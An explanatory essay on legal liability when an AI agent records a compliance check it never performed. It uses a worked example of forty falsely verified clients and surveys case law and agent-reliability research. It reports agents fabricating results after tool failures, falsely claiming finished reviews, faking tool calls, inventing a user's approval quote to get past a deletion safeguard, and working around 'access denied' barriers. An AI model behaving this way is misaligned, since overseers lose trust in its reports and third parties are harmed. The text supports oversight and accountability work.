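# Legal liability when an AI agent records a compliance check it never performed

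## Verification duties, AI agents and who can be held liable

A verification duty is a legal obligation to establish a fact about a person, such as age or identity, before or while dealing with them. Banks have owed such duties for decades under money-laundering law. In the United Kingdom, websites that carry pornography must now find out whether a visitor is a child, and company directors must have their identity verified. Firms have started to hand this work to AI agents. An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out a task in several steps, using other tools and with little supervision. An agent can record a check as done when it skipped the check or did something that tested nothing. Such an entry is referred to here as an "unperformed check". The firm, its staff, its suppliers and the people harmed may then disagree about who is liable. Legislators wrote most of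 the relevant law with human clerks in mind.

### Why private firms do the checking

The state could do all of these checks itself, and sometimes does. *Why identity verification is good for business* (Companies House, 2025) explains that a director can verify their identity directly with Companies House, which keeps the public register of British companies, or through an authorised corporate service provider (ACSP). An ACSP is a private business under anti-money-laundering supervision that Companies House allows to verify identities on its behalf. Most other checks have no public route and fall to whichever firm deals with the person while a refusal would still be useful, such as before an account opens or a video plays.

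Verification duties have different aims. Money-laundering law aims to stop criminals from moving money under false names. Companies House wants a more accurate register, so that people who rely on its data make better decisions. Ofcom, the communications regulator, says in *Age assurance duties under the Online Safety Act* (2024) that the age checks it describes are meant to protect children; "age assurance" covers any method of establishing or estimating a user's age. In each case most of the benefit goes to people other than the firm. The firm can even lose business by checking properly, as when a bank turns away a launderer or a website turns away a fifteen-year-old. Firms therefore have little reason to check carefully unless they face consequences for failing to, which is why liability matters so much here.

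### Four shapes of duty

Verification duties come in four shapes, and the same unperformed check can break one while leaving another intact.

Some duties require the provider to achieve a result. The British rule for sites that publish their own pornography comes close, because the provider must ensure that children are "not normally able" to encounter it. But Parliament also prescribed the means (age verification, age estimation or both), and the word "normally" presumably allows for occasional failures.

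A firm with a duty to carry out a prescribed procedure complies by taking the required steps, whatever the result. *The Registrar (Identity Verification and Authorised Corporate Service Providers) Regulations 2024* (2024), a draft that the Secretary of State made into law in January 2025, imposes a duty of this kind. The evidence of a person's identity must be of a type that the registrar of companies specifies in rules, and a firm cannot substitute its own impression of a client, even one it knows well.

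A firm can meet a duty to take reasonable steps even if a precaution failed, provided its precautions were adequate. The *Online Safety Act 2023* (2023) requires services that host users' posts to operate "proportionate systems and processes" designed to prevent children from encountering the most harmful kinds of content. In other cases, reasonable steps are a defence, and a firm that has broken a stricter duty avoids liability if it can show that it took proper care.

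Last, a firm may owe a duty to make a true statement to an authority. The government's *Explanatory Note* to the same draft regulations describes two ways a person's identity counts as verified for company law: the registrar verifies it, or the registrar receives a "verification statement" about the person. On that wording, the person's legal position changes when the statement is delivered, not when someone inspects a passport. A false statement would seem to change it too, at least until somebody notices.

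### AI agents and older compliance software

*The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), published by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a group of four British regulators, proposes a practical test. A service is an agent if its underlying technology enables it to take in data, make decisions and carry out actions. An agent must do more than look up information. It uses what it finds in a loop of planning and acting, often by calling other software, until it has finished a task of several steps. The ICO, the data protection regulator, distinguishes agentic from generative AI in a similar way, saying that agentic systems add tools and new ways of interacting with the world to a model's ability to produce text.

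An AI agent contains at least one AI model and scaffolding, the ordinary software that passes data into and out of the model. Together they let the agent plan, use tools and remember what it has done. The DRCF ranks systems on five levels of autonomy, from a "tool" that does only what a user asks in the moment, through the "assistant", the "operator" and the "collaborator", to an "autonomous actor" that manages its own resources. An operator "handles a bounded workflow end-to-end once you authorise it", copes with routine exceptions and reports back when it has finished. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most working deployments at the assistant and operator levels. Models have improved since, but a checking job needs no more autonomy than an operator has.

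In *Reasoning agents enter the onboarding process for banks*, Patil, Bid and Basu (2026) expect banks to use agents to coordinate the whole process of checking customers, which separate departments now carry out one step after another. All three work for IBM, which gives them an interest in this prediction, and their article is more a forecast than a record of what banks have done.

Older compliance software follows steps that someone wrote in advance. It sends a passport image to a reading service and sets the client's status to "verified" if a match comes back. If an error comes back, it does whatever the programmer chose, which in a sensible design means stopping the file and queuing it for a person. An agent starts from a goal, such as "verify these clients", and works out the steps as it goes. When the reading service fails, it may try again, look for another route, ask someone or carry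 on. The DRCF describes agentic systems as able to plan so that they reach the goal even when something fails unexpectedly. Buyers pay for that persistence, but it also means that perhaps nobody decided beforehand what should happen to a client's file while the reading service is down.

Older software could also fail to verify what it processed. SKAT, the Danish tax authority, ran a largely automated system for tax refunds. Dechert's *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit* recounts that the system paid out once a claim arrived in the correct form, with no meaningful check on whether its contents were true. This gap was built into the process, so it affected every claim in the same way, and anyone who studied the process could have found it. An AI agent, by contrast, may check 960 clients properly and 40 not at all while using the same software and instructions.

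### An example: forty clients recorded as verified

Suppose a firm sets up companies for its clients and files their papers. It is under money-laundering supervision, and Companies House has authorised it as a corporate service provider (an ACSP), so it must carry out two sets of checks on the people who come to it. The first is customer due diligence, the identity and risk checks that money-laundering law requires of banks and other regulated businesses. The identity part is often called "know-your-customer". The second is the identity check on each future director, which ends with a statement to Companies House.

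The firm buys an agent from a supplier, which built it on another company's model, and gives it 1,000 clients to verify. For each client, the agent is supposed to send the identity document to an outside document-reading service, compare the answer with the client's details and record the outcome. One day the service fails for some hours, and the agent records 40 clients as verified anyway. A manager approves the 40 in a batch, and the firm tells Companies House that it has verified them. Thirty-nine are who they claim to be, but the other is an impostor who has used somebody else's name and goes on to defraud the new company's customers.

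Judged by results, the firm got one client in 1,000 wrong, but it failed to take the prescribed steps for 40. Its statements to Companies House are false for all 40, including the 39 genuine clients, because it said it had checked them and it had not. Whether the firm took reasonable steps can't be counted client by client. That depends on facts the example does not yet include: whether the firm had an alarm for failures of the reading service, whether anyone re-examined a sample of the agent's files, and what the manager could see before approving the batch.

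Without the impostor, the procedure would still have failed 40 times and the 40 statements would still have been false, but nobody would have lost money, and quite possibly nobody would have found out.

### Who might answer, and in what way

English law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, as Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, so the agent cannot be fined, prosecuted or sued. Liability can therefore fall only on the people and companies around it. The formation firm is the deployer, meaning that it puts the agent to work, while the supplier built or sold it. Within the firm, the people involved are the manager who approved the batch, the directors who decided to use an agent and the staff who ran it. The model developer is further up the supply chain, and Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) adds data providers to that chain. The DRCF describes a "many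 hands problem", in which each company controls part of the system and accountability fragments among them.

The people checked are on the other side. Most are blameless, although the 39 now have a recorded verification that nobody carried out. The victims are the customers the impostor defrauded and the person whose name the impostor took. The authorities are Companies House, the firm's money-laundering supervisor and, for a website with an age check, Ofcom.

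Liability can take four forms, and one unperformed check may give rise to all of them.

A regulator can impose a penalty, usually on the firm, and often does not have to show that anyone suffered a loss. British regulators hold that a firm still has its duties when an agent acts autonomously. The Information Commissioner repeated this warning in October 2026, as Hodge (2026) reported in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*.

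A prosecutor can charge the firm or a person in it with a criminal offence. Many offences require a guilty state of mind, such as knowing that a statement was false. This requirement is hard to apply when only software handled the file. Other offences carry strict liability, which requires no proof of fault or knowledge.

The remaining two forms of liability are civil. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) divides civil liability by its source. Some comes from contract, and the law imposes the rest regardless of what the parties agreed. A victim who sues for damages will usually need the second kind. The defrauded customers contracted with the impostor's company, not the formation firm, so they would have to argue something like negligence and persuade a court that the firm owed them a duty of care and that the missing check caused their loss. The formation firm is better placed against its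 supplier because it can bring a contractual claim, though the value of that claim depends on the terms it signed. Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) describes contract as the main way companies in an AI supply chain divide liability among themselves, with negligence applying where no contract exists.

### Litigation so far

No court appears to have ruled yet on a case in which an AI agent recorded a compliance check it never performed. Any account of the law therefore has to draw on statutes, regulators' statements, and cases about human employees and older software. Some recent decisions involve AI, but they concern other wrongs.

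Two rulings deal with false information that a company's AI gave to the public. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which respondents to the DRCF's consultation raised, a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for its chatbot's bad advice to a passenger. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the argument that users can check for themselves. Both rulings put the loss on the company that offered the AI to the public, but in both cases someone outside the company had read the false information. A false record of a compliance check is internal, so a victim may never see it.

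The closest American decision concerns Perplexity, an AI company whose browser includes an agent that can shop on Amazon for the user. Amazon sued under the federal anti-hacking statute and its Californian equivalent. On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted a lower court's order against Perplexity. It held that the agent "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", and that it was the user who had used it to access Amazon's computers. The judges reached this view even though Perplexity's servers had been sending the agent instructions on how to navigate the site. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that they applied much the same reasoning to the Californian statute, which is broader and also covers a person who causes the access.

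By analogy, the formation firm would be the natural defendant, ahead of the supplier or the model developer, because the firm set the agent its task. But the analogy is weak. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) stresses that the court decided only what "access" means on these facts, left open whether a developer with more control might be liable, and did not address negligence. The court also remarked that there is "little to no existing caselaw" on allocating responsibility for AI agents. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case (FindLaw, 2026).

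In a test of developers' liability, California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The complaint, as summarised in EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026), alleges that unsafe tests let AI agents reach outside systems, cites a July incident involving about 700 agents, and seeks $2,500 for each violation proved. The allegations are unproven and concern what agents did to other people's computers, and no one in the case had asked an agent to verify anything.

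The best guide for England is a legal statement on AI harms, which is not itself law, published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes the use of English law for new technology. 4 Pump Court's *The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) acknowledges that "few cases have yet reached the courts" in this area. The statement concludes that existing legal principles can deal with such harms. According to Whittaker, courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements, so this one may carry weight. But the statement, Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, covers only private law and harms that nobody intended. It therefore bears on claims by the defrauded customers and on the contract with the supplier, but not on the penalties and offences that a verification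 duty usually brings.

Among cases about older software, SKAT's is the closest to the example. The authority sued over refunds that it said it had paid on false claims. To establish fraudulent misrepresentation, it had to prove that it relied on what the claimants told it. Dechert notes that reliance was a key issue at trial because the system paid any claim that arrived in the right form. The court dismissed the claim, and the Court of Appeal will hear SKAT's appeal in March 2027. The formation firm could face the same difficulty if it sued its impostor for deceit, because it would have to identify who, or what, had believed the false passport when the agent had never had it read.

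## How an AI agent records a check it did not make

An AI agent that verifies a client usually leaves an entry in the file with a name, the word "verified" and a date. Before writing it, the agent reads an instruction, makes a plan, calls a tool and receives a result. Afterwards, it summarises the work for a person. Any of these steps can go wrong without changing the entry, so the formation firm's entries for its 40 unchecked clients look exactly like those for the other 960.

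### From the instruction to the tool call

Unlike older compliance software, an AI agent often decides when to call a tool. *AI Application in Anti-Money Laundering for Sustainable and Transparent Financial Systems* (2025) describes a know-your-customer agent in which GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, chooses when to query the customer database. The model is instructed to treat the database tools as its only source of truth and to call them whenever it needs specific data. Such an instruction makes the call likely but does not guarantee it.

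In *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a test of agents that have to follow long written policies, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had to ask an insurer to approve a patient's treatment. It skipped the step of opening the laboratory results, sent the request, and then reported that it had handled the case "strictly according to the Standard Operating Procedure".

Sometimes the scaffolding, the software that carries out the model's tool requests, is part of the cause. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 runs in which commercial models gave a wrong answer and no tool ran. In 462 of them, the model had written its tool request and its final answer in a single output. The scaffolding accepted the final answer and stopped without sending the request, so the answer gave the result the model had predicted.

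A call can also cover the wrong people. The agent might send a passport under another client's number, which puts a genuine pass on the wrong file, or it might work from an incomplete list. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent received only half the rows of a table. It added them up and reported 32,000 as the "total revenue across all rows", when the true figure was 48,750. An agent that received half a client list might likewise report that it had verified everyone.

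### When the tool fails

How an agent responds to a tool failure seems to depend heavily on how the tool reports it. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal systems, including bank accounts, that an agent could answer only by calling a tool. The tool always returned something unusable. The main analysis covers 688 of the questions. Under instructions like those of a real deployment, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly 14.1% of the time. It either stated a value that the tool had not validly supplied or blamed an invented policy for withholding one.

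The rate was zero when the tool returned an explicit error and 45.3% when it returned the status "ok" with the value blacked out. For an identity check, a reading service that is plainly down may therefore be safer than one that returns "ok" with an unusable match field.

Kaynar and colleagues tested longer jobs, with four agents, 30 tasks and 2,100 runs in which they had set up a tool to fail. The agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 5.5% of runs with DeepSeek-V4 and 25.9% with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Partial data caused the most errors, with invented or wrong answers in 38.3% of runs. The rate was still 15.3% when access was denied, so a visible error did not give the protection that Sethi and colleagues found. The longer tasks may explain the difference, because an agent with eight tools has other places to look for an answer and more chances to get it wrong.

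In 91% of the runs where agents received degraded data, they repeated the faulty call at most once and based their answer on whatever it returned. The researchers call this "silent ingestion".

None of these tasks involved passports, and several of the models are small or more than a year old, so the percentages are weak evidence about a current compliance product. The way the agents failed is more relevant, because a reading service, like a database, can return an incomplete result. The remedies are fairly easy to add. Sethi and colleagues added one sentence requiring the model to declare the retrieval "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Kaynar and colleagues used a second model and ordinary code to check answers against the tools' output, which cut invented answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. In a separate test of 100 tasks, Zhu, Xie and colleagues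 (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, found that the rate of invented details ranged from 0.8% to 28.3% across the conditions they compared. Useful responses were most common in the condition with the lowest rate, so honesty about a failure need not make an agent less helpful. A firm that left out such precautions might struggle to show that it took reasonable steps.

### From the result to the record and the summary

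An agent can write a record about something it never saw. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking travel. It clicked through the site without capturing the page, said it could see the reservation details, and created two real calendar entries with the status "confirmed". Anyone who opened the calendar later would have taken them as evidence of a booking.

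In other cases the agent does run a check, but a weaker one than the policy requires. The failure categories in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) include opening a customer's account on a name alone, skipping required security questions and accepting identification below the policy's standard. *VAmoS Bench* (2026) tests a telephone agent for a fictional bank. The bank's policy requires the last four digits of a card, a name, and either the address or the phone number on file. An agent that stopped after the name would have completed only part of that check. *HANDBOOK.md* also describes agents that performed the required verification and then acted against its result. The file would then contain both a genuine failed check and a "verified" status.

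The agent's summary can hide the fact that a check was never made. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) points out that a supervisor may see only the final output when the event that mattered was an earlier tool call. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) adds that the system that did the work may also write the explanation and confidence statement that people use to judge it.

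### Unfinished work reported as finished

The largest body of evidence on false completion reports comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They gave 12 models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or the vetting of mathematical proofs. The agents could have read every file, since the tools worked and the files fitted within each model's memory. A program then checked the log of tool calls to see which files the agent had opened. The test was generous, since one distinctive line was enough for a file to count.

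In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, it explicitly claimed to have finished, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The share of incomplete reviews in which the agent misled in one of these ways ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. In runs where the agent falsely claimed a full review, it missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% in runs where it opened every file. Requiring the agents to share the work with helper agents improved coverage, but when a review was still incomplete, the agents failed to disclose this in 83% to 100% of reports, depending on the model.

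This experiment is the closest in the research to the formation firm's batch of clients, because the work is long, repetitive and possible to complete. But Smyth and colleagues made the jobs demanding on purpose, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they warn against applying the rates to all agent work. A firm can also avoid much of the problem by starting a separate run for each client and having ordinary software count the results, whereas the agents in the experiment had to keep their own tally.

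Agents do not necessarily report their work more accurately when the task is easy. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents that operate simulated personal apps, where a program can inspect the database afterwards. Among agents that signal when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a false signal of success. The rate was higher on easier tasks, where agents declared they were finished after very little exploration. By contrast, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found more cheating on its hardest tasks. Identity checks are mostly easy, so Advani's finding is probably more relevant to them.

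### The right outcome with a step missing

A test that looked only at outcomes would have passed the formation firm's agent on the 39 genuine clients it never checked. *CXBench* (2026), a set of 120 customer-service tasks in regulated industries including banking, also tests whether agents complete required steps. In its opening example, two agents file the same dispute over an unauthorised payment, but only one gives the customer a required notice. *CXBench* cautions that a good score does not establish that a real deployment complies with the law.

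*BABA-Bench* (2026) measured how often agents break procedural rules when they pursue long cases on behalf of patients. Agents reached every required outcome in 921 of 1,974 runs but broke at least one rule in 254 of those 921. In 126 of those 254 runs, they acted or sent a message without supporting evidence. Claude Opus 5 completed the most cases and broke a rule in 36% of those. Across all models, the share of completed runs with a broken rule rose from 11% in the lightest cases to 45% in the hardest.

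Other tests give higher figures, but they are less relevant to identity checks. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) found a procedural violation in 48 of 58 customer-service runs that had earned a perfect score, all by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. In *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), two small open models broke a policy in 123 of 164 runs and 151 of 163 runs on airline and retail tasks. Those policies include rules on how to communicate with customers, so a violation can be much less serious than a missing check.

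None of these tests measured how often an agent marks a customer's identity as verified without verifying it. Research on fraud and money-laundering work has mostly addressed other questions. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a system whose developers tested it on 500 card-fraud investigations. They looked mainly at how much evidence it recovered, whether its reasoning was consistent and how much text it processed.

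### What the developers report

AI companies publish a "system card" with each major model, describing their own tests of it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives a far lower rate of false reports than Smyth and colleagues do. An automated classifier flagged 0.18% of training episodes because the model's final report contradicted what it had done, down from 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The 0.18% is a share of all episodes, including those in which the model finished the job and had no failure to misreport, and the classifier flags only clear-cut cases.

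How often a model misreports its work also depends on the task. Digital Applied (2026) reports a test from Anthropic's June 2026 card in which models had to summarise a coding session with failing tests and unfinished features. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time. Yet in the file reviews run by Smyth and colleagues, Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 runs. A firm that chose Fable 5 because of its coding result would know little about how the model handles a long list.

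OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also shows improvement. On coding tasks chosen to provoke false reports, including false reports of verification, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misled four times as often as Astra. When a search tool was missing, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks with each model. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, a category that includes overclaiming success, in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. OpenAI does not expect the rates from its provocative tests to match those in ordinary use, and warns that its internal coding work differs from customers' work.

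Ryan Greenblatt, who helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, is more sceptical. Transformer reported that he did "not find it encouraging" that specific kinds of misbehaviour had fallen from a high rate to almost zero between the two models. Still, the newest models seem to report more honestly on the tests their developers chose. A deployer would have to test for itself how they behave when a document-reading service is down.

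### Why training can favour a false report

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, a convincing false report scores as high as a true one. An honest report that the agent left some files unread may score lower. Many systems also give one score to the whole attempt, so a skipped step gets the same reward as the good work around it.

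Smyth and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The grader may have been unable to tell finished work from work that only looked finished, in which case the model would have learned to make its work look finished. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the model always did the work it reported. Training would then never have separated finishing a task from reporting it as finished, and the difference would show only later, on longer or duller jobs.

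They did not test either explanation, but the developers' experience gives the first some support. OpenAI blamed false claims by its earlier o3 model on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still claimed to have completed 48.4% of the reviews they had left incomplete. Anthropic found that about half of its training environments for computer use either rewarded shortcuts or left room for them, and it withdrew them from future training until it could improve them.

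A deployer can also add pressure. Sethi and colleagues compared the standard instructions that come with popular agent-building kits and found the highest rate of dishonest answers, 24.67%, under the set that most firmly required a final answer. None of the nine kits they audited included instructions for what the model should do when a tool failed. A firm that tells its agent to clear the queue by five o'clock, or pays its supplier per completed file, may also make dishonest answers more likely.

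### Errors and conduct that looks deceptive

A false entry may result from an error rather than anything like a lie, as when the scaffolding stops a run before the tool call goes out or the agent accepts a truncated result as complete. Sethi and colleagues count an answer as dishonest even if the model only repeats a corrupted value, which in a human clerk would look more like carelessness.

Researchers have found ways to classify these cases without deciding whether an agent can intend anything. Smyth and colleagues check only whether the final report contradicts the agent's own log. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses a stricter test, under which conduct is a violation only if there is direct evidence that the agent registered the failure and then used the resulting action or claim of success. An agent that noted "service unavailable" in its working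 and then wrote "verified" would probably meet this test, but one that received no error message would not.

Anthropic's September card describes a case that looks worse. Fable 5.1 needed a user's explicit approval before a deletion, and it met the requirement by supplying a quotation from the user that the user had never written. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and judged that they served the user's task rather than a goal of the model's own. Anyone can establish from the log that the quotation was false, but not whether there was an intention behind it.

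### When the person being checked uses an agent

The person being checked may also have an agent. Shi and DiFranzo note that an agent working in a web browser can navigate forms and submit changes. An agent sent to fetch a video might tick a box that says "I am over 18" just to reach the video, and a client's agent might answer identity questions from documents on the client's computer. The firm's software would then have run its check and kept a genuine log, but the answer would have come from the agent. If the check was meant to test the person, it would still not have been performed.

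There is little direct evidence on how often AI agents record checks they did not make. OpenAI tested how its models respond to barriers such as "access denied" messages, with its usual safeguards off. Astra looked for another way to finish the task in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These were mostly low-stakes workplace tasks, not identity checks. Tick-box checks seem the most exposed, since an agent can complete them without anything that only the person has.

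### What a real check leaves behind

A real check involves an exchange with an outside computer, which leaves traces beyond the agent's own account. The tool log should show the request, the client and document it concerned, the raw reply, and any errors or retries. The reading service should have its own receipt, with a transaction number and a result, and probably a line on its invoice. Timestamps should put the request first, the reply second and the "verified" entry last. Forty "verified" entries made during an outage, with no replies before them, would reveal the formation firm's problem.

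Logs of this kind are much better for detecting false success than the agent's own account. In Advani's study, AI judges looking for false success in the simulated apps scored at best 0.54, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector that used the sequence of tool calls scored 0.95.

The log has to be kept where the agent cannot write to it, though. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's finding that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face incident contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. A receipt held by the reading service is more credible because the agent did not write it. Public documents about agents rarely describe this sort of independent checking. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 of them and found that 37 clearly described monitoring traces, but only 4 clearly described an independent validator. Companies may have controls that they do not publish.

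Jenkins and colleagues would also keep the model version, the data it used and any approvals, so that someone can reconstruct the circumstances later. They warn that another company may hold the logs, and that the logs may contain personal data that the firm is supposed to protect. Each receipt also needs to identify the client and the document. Otherwise, a thousand receipts for a thousand clients would look complete even if the agent had sent one passport twice and another not at all.

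## Whose act and whose knowledge: attributing the agent's false record

If the logs show that nobody checked the 40 clients, the formation firm may argue that the agent made the false entries and that no human knew about them. Whether that helps depends on attribution, the legal rules that treat an act or a state of mind as a company's own. The argument is a weak way to deny that the firm made the entries, and British regulators have rejected that use of it in advance, but it may be quite a strong way to deny that the firm knew about them.

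### What British regulators have said

In March 2026 the four regulators in the DRCF wrote that an agent's autonomy "does not remove organisational responsibility" for complying with the law. Their paper opens with a notice that readers should not take it as indicating any member's policy. The regulators also wrote that when agents exchange data with no human watching, firms may struggle to establish who controls the data and therefore who has to comply with data protection law.

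The ICO had already given a reason for holding organisations responsible. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its January 2026 report on agentic AI, it accepts that developers and deployers do not fully control what an agent does, but says they still decide whether to deploy it and how much risk to tolerate. The ICO left its detailed expectations for a later statutory code, so the January report is not formal guidance.

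In October, Richard Nevinson, the ICO's director of technology regulation, said in a press statement, which is not legally binding, that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that the ICO had been questioning OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta about agents that reportedly bypassed protections. The ICO also opened a call for evidence to inform the code. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) lists its themes, which include logging and who counts as the "controller", the organisation legally responsible for personal data. The ICO was therefore sure that some organisation is responsible but was still asking which one. Courts will have to take the finished code into account where it is relevant, although failing to follow it will not in itself make a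 firm liable.

The most direct guidance comes from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law. *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible for an agent "in the same way you are responsible for what an employee does", even if another company designed or supplied it. A business that breaks consumer law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The guidance is not legally binding, as RPC notes in *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026). Businesses' legal duties come from the legislation that the regulators are interpreting.

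### Why an agent is not quite like an employee

The CMA's comparison with an employee does not hold in every area of English law. An employer is vicariously liable for many wrongs that its employees commit at work. If a clerk commits a tort (a civil wrong such as negligence) by carelessly skipping a check, the victim can sue the employer without proving that it was at fault in hiring, training or supervising the clerk.

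The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce concludes in its July 2026 legal statement that a firm cannot be vicariously liable for an AI agent. The law firm Mishcon de Reya explains in *AI and liability: UKJT publishes its final statement* (2026) that vicarious liability requires another legal person who is liable for the harm, and an AI system is not a legal person. A firm can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses an agent. If the formation firm's manager negligently approved the batch of 40, the firm would be vicariously liable, provided the manager owed the victim a duty of care.

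American law may develop differently. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) suggests that courts could plausibly extend employers' liability to AI agents that act for their designers or users. English courts could in theory do the same, but they would first have to accept that something other than a person can commit a tort.

The CMA can still be right about consumer law, because that legislation places duties directly on the business. Nobody has to show that the agent committed a wrong and then attribute it to the firm. Most verification duties work this way too.

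Some common-law duties are also non-delegable, meaning that the holder stays liable for their performance no matter who or what is given the task. The taskforce added non-delegable duties to the final version of its statement. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* describes the taskforce's example of an NHS trust that uses another company's diagnostic tool. The trust could be liable to a patient harmed by a fault in the tool, even if it took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

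This would probably not help the customers whom the impostor defrauded. English courts have recognised such duties mainly where the victim was already in the defendant's care. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a school could owe such a duty to a pupil during a swimming lesson run by outside contractors. The defrauded customers had no comparable relationship with the formation firm and may never have heard of it.

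### Negligence and the agent's autonomous acts

Without vicarious liability, a victim usually has to show that a human or a company was negligent. The taskforce expects courts to look for negligence in decisions about the system. It thinks a professional is likely to be negligent if they use an untested system without investigating it or fail to oversee its output. Having no alarm for outages could likewise count against the formation firm. The victim must also show that the firm owed them a duty of care, which is difficult when the loss is purely financial and the victim is a stranger.

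The firm might then argue that the agent's independent act broke the chain of causation between the firm's carelessness and the loss. A third person's deliberate act often breaks that chain. The taskforce gives the example of a knife manufacturer, which is generally not liable when a criminal uses one of its knives to injure someone.

It treats an agent's own acts differently. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes its conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm from an AI acting autonomously, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". Much would depend on the system's capabilities and limitations, its level of autonomy, and the supervision it received or should have received. Freshfields places this test within the law of causation, so a claimant must still prove a duty of care and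 a breach.

On this test, the formation firm would struggle to call the 40 entries unforeseeable. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rates at which their models misreport their work, and outages of document-reading services are ordinary. The taskforce's phrase "acts of the kind in question" seems to favour a broad description of the act, such as "recording a check that did not happen", over the narrow one the firm might offer, that this agent marked these clients as verified after this particular error. The firm also could not benefit from having failed to supervise the agent, since the test includes supervision that should have taken place.

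The same test could favour a firm whose agent failed in a new way despite careful testing, or one whose supplier had secretly changed how the agent handled errors. The result in both cases would depend on what the firm could have anticipated when it chose its controls.

The taskforce's statement is not binding, although its chair, Sir Geoffrey Vos, is a leading judge. The statement covers only private law, and Whittaker lists data protection and public authorities' use of AI among its exclusions. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce also accepts that courts may find it difficult to hold AI providers liable for more autonomous systems unless tort law develops.

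### Statements that become the firm's own

A firm may also be liable for telling someone that the check had taken place. Enyo Law reports that no English authority decides whether an AI can make a statement "on behalf" of a legal person. The taskforce would look at whether the firm presented the AI as communicating for it or adopted the AI's output.

In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, decided in February 2024, a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for incorrect information from its chatbot. The chatbot had told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its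 own actions, and called it a "remarkable submission". It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The Canadian small-claims decision treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website, which fits the taskforce's approach, though the decision does not bind an English court. In *New statement on liability for AI harms*, Slaughter and May explain that courts should look for negligence in careless design, testing or deployment, not in the output itself. They add that someone who merely passes on text labelled as AI-generated, with no knowledge or belief about it, probably takes no responsibility for its accuracy.

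The formation firm could not easily use such a label. It told Companies House, in its own name, that it had verified 40 people. A note that this statement was AI-generated and might contain errors would defeat the purpose of having an authorised firm make it. The firm made the statement itself, whatever the agent's legal status, but liability for it may still depend on what somebody at the firm knew.

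### California's bar on blaming autonomy

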